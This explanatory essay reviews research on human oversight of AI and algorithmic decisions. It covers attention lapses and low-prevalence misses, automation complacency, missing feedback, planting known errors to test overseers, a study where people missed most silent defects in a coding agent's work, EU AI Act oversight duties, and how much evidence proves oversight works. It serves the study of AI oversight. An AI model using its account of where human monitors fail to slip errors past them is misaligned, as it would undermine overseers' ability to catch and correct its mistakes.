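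A drop in sensitivity has no such benefit. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Someone whose mind has wandered misses a target because she hasn't taken in the evidence, not because she is judging it by a stricter standard.

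The two explanations call for different remedies. A supervisor could correct an unsuitable criterion by changing the penalties for misses and false alarms, but this may do little for a person whose mind wanders in the third hour. A researcher who records only misses can't tell the two problems apart.

Research on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor reliable automation too little, raises a further difficulty. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that after about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. The difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task.

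A ten-minute experiment would end before complacency had much effect, and complacency might not develop at all if participants had no other task. Alternating blocks of good and bad advice could also keep participants more alert than they would be with a system that works steadily for months. These choices all make oversight look better in the laboratory than it would be at work.

### When overseers never learn the outcome

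The caseworker can adjust her criterion only if she learns whether the decisions she approved were right. Without that feedback, she can't tell her 10 misses from her 9,452 correct approvals, so she can't know whether she is catching 80 percent of errors or 20 percent.

Partial feedback may be worse than none. Decisions that a reviewer stops will often get a second look, so she is more likely to hear about her false alarms than about the errors she missed. If one decision in 200 is wrong, she would learn that 93 percent of her stops were unnecessary. She would naturally respond by stopping fewer decisions, which might be a mistake if the errors she missed did serious harm.

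People who got no feedback when they talked to chatbots had a similar problem. They followed an advisor that was always wrong as often as one that was always right. But they at least had their own answers, which the chatbot contradicted, while an overseer may see no sign that the advice might be wrong until an applicant appeals.

### Do oversight rules assume too much?

Many laws and policies nevertheless treat human oversight as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. The first is that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Some policies let an official override the algorithm, but people often override it in the wrong cases. Others require the official's involvement to be "meaningful", for example by ensuring she understands the algorithm, but understanding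 it better doesn't reliably help her spot its mistakes.

The second flaw follows from the first. Requiring oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, because any remaining mistakes appear to be the overseer's responsibility. The agency that bought the algorithm and the company that sold it then escape some of the blame. In the housing example, the caseworker would have to answer for the 10 errors she missed, even though nobody had checked whether a person could catch them at that rate.

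Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could then review the plan. This proposal can be sound even if the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. Experiments in which people fail to correct an algorithm don't prove that no training or procedure could help them, but an agency that relies on oversight still needs some reason to think its own overseers can correct the algorithm.

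Human oversight helps in some tasks. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cite research in which people and a system together decided more accurately when the system limited the person's choice to a set of proposed answers. But they describe the overall evidence as mixed. Training overseers or showing them the system's confidence has improved oversight in some studies, but not consistently.

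Interface design has produced mixed results too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three user studies on checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Participants missed small but important errors when they had to read through a long list of the agent's steps. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An organisation that adopted it might save time but wrongly conclude from its staff's confidence that they were catching more errors.

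### Planting errors to keep overseers alert

Another remedy is to plant known errors among the real outputs and tell overseers afterwards whether they caught them. This raises the error rate overseers encounter and gives them feedback on their misses. If an agency added 200 planted errors to the 10,000 housing decisions, the caseworker would catch 160 of them as well as 40 real ones. The share of her stops that were justified would rise from 7 to 29 percent, even if the planted errors did not make her more attentive.

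The evidence that planting works is limited. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback increased the detection of rare targets. It also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain may have come from a lower criterion for reporting a target.

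*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine the same images. This is the relevant comparison for an organisation with a limited budget, because preparing and checking planted errors takes staff time that could go to a second examination.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If every error the agency plants is a wrong income figure, caseworkers will learn to check incomes, and their scores will be weak evidence of whether they would notice that the system had misread a disability.

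### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) planted obvious and silent errors in a coding agent's work and tracked what people did after the obvious ones. Thirty-six people each completed six Python programming tasks with the agent, in two rounds of three. In one task per round, the agent's code was correct. In another, the code failed the automated checks and included a comment that exposed the problem. In the third, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement.

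Participants' code had to pass checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, test it with their own examples and question the agent. Unlike most participants in the advice experiments, they were therefore both responsible for finding mistakes and able to correct them.

They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high after a miss as after a success, so asking overseers how sure they were would not have revealed the misses. Time was a better indicator. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of that difference is the time it takes to fix a defect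 after finding it.

As expected from the list of requirements, more competent programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. These figures are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) when the task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. The difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty. However, all 11 of the later cases came from six people, and success rates ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks.

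Dissanayake and colleagues also compared silent defects before and after the visible failure in each round and found almost no difference (39 against 40 percent). This comparison is weakened because everyone met a visible failure in the first round, so in the second round even the "before" group had already seen one. The 40 percent figure also doesn't match the counts, since 12 and 1 make 13 successes out of 35, or 37 percent. Using only the first round would give a cleaner test, although with half as many cases.

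Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28 to 51 percent. This fits the argument that overseers need to learn outcomes, but everyone saw the results, so practice could also explain the improvement. A group that did both rounds without seeing results would have shown how much people improve from practice alone.

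A third of the tasks contained a silent defect and another third a visible one, far more than a usable coding agent should produce. People who search images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of programmers, they would resolve an even smaller share of silent defects in ordinary work. They might do better for other reasons, such as knowing the code or having colleagues who review it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and have to supervise agents while the agents work.

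### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. *Article 14*, as currently published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect unexpected behaviour, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

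Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. The system's provider must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. That awareness may not be enough. Peters and Scharlau's warning to stay sceptical did not improve people's performance with a fallible AI, and the programmers knew that a passing check guaranteed little. Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate or maximum false-alarm rate.

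For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If each person would catch 80 percent of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 96 percent (1 − 0.2²). If each would also wrongly reject 5 percent of correct matches, together they would reject 9.75 percent. But their mistakes are probably related. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* warns that people who see the same low rate of positives can make correlated errors, so a second person may catch fewer additional false matches than calculated.

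These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that organisations using high-risk systems must still make sure their overseers are competent.

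There is no settled way to check compliance with human oversight requirements. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has been trained and that a stop button exists. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they detect its errors and intervene correctly. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation could pass it with overseers who catch almost nothing. The empirical test measures overseers' performance directly, but it is expensive and its result may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer.

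### Which claims a test can support

Showing that oversight falls short of a standard takes far less evidence than showing that it meets one. Suppose a regulator wanted overseers to catch at least 95 percent of serious errors. If they missed three of the first ten planted errors, the regulator could be fairly sure they fell short, because overseers who met the standard would do that badly only about 1 percent of the time. To show that they met the standard, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the regulator would need to see them catch 59 errors in a row. If one output in 200 contained a serious error, they would have to check about 11,800 outputs without missing one.

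Laboratory conditions add to this imbalance. Frequent errors and short sessions make an overseer's job easier, so failure in the laboratory is a reason to expect failure at work, while success may disappear once errors become rare. The inference isn't certain, because experiments can also make the job harder, with unfamiliar tasks and no colleagues to ask. The silent-defect experiment therefore supports only the claim that automated checks followed by one person's review let through most defects of that kind in short, unfamiliar programming tasks. A software company can't use it to estimate how many defects its own reviewers miss.

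A claim that oversight works in deployment needs evidence from the workplace. The housing agency could plant a few errors a month among real decisions, withdraw them before they affected anyone, and record both the misses and the needless stops. If 60 caseworkers each received one planted error a month, the agency could establish within a month that they met the 95 percent standard, but only if they caught all 60. If they missed one, the agency would need about 93 planted errors in total, which would take a second month. Knowing that planted errors existed might make the caseworkers more careful, but they would still know this for as long as the programme continued. The agency would have to repeat the test after a major update to the system, because the new version may make different mistakes.
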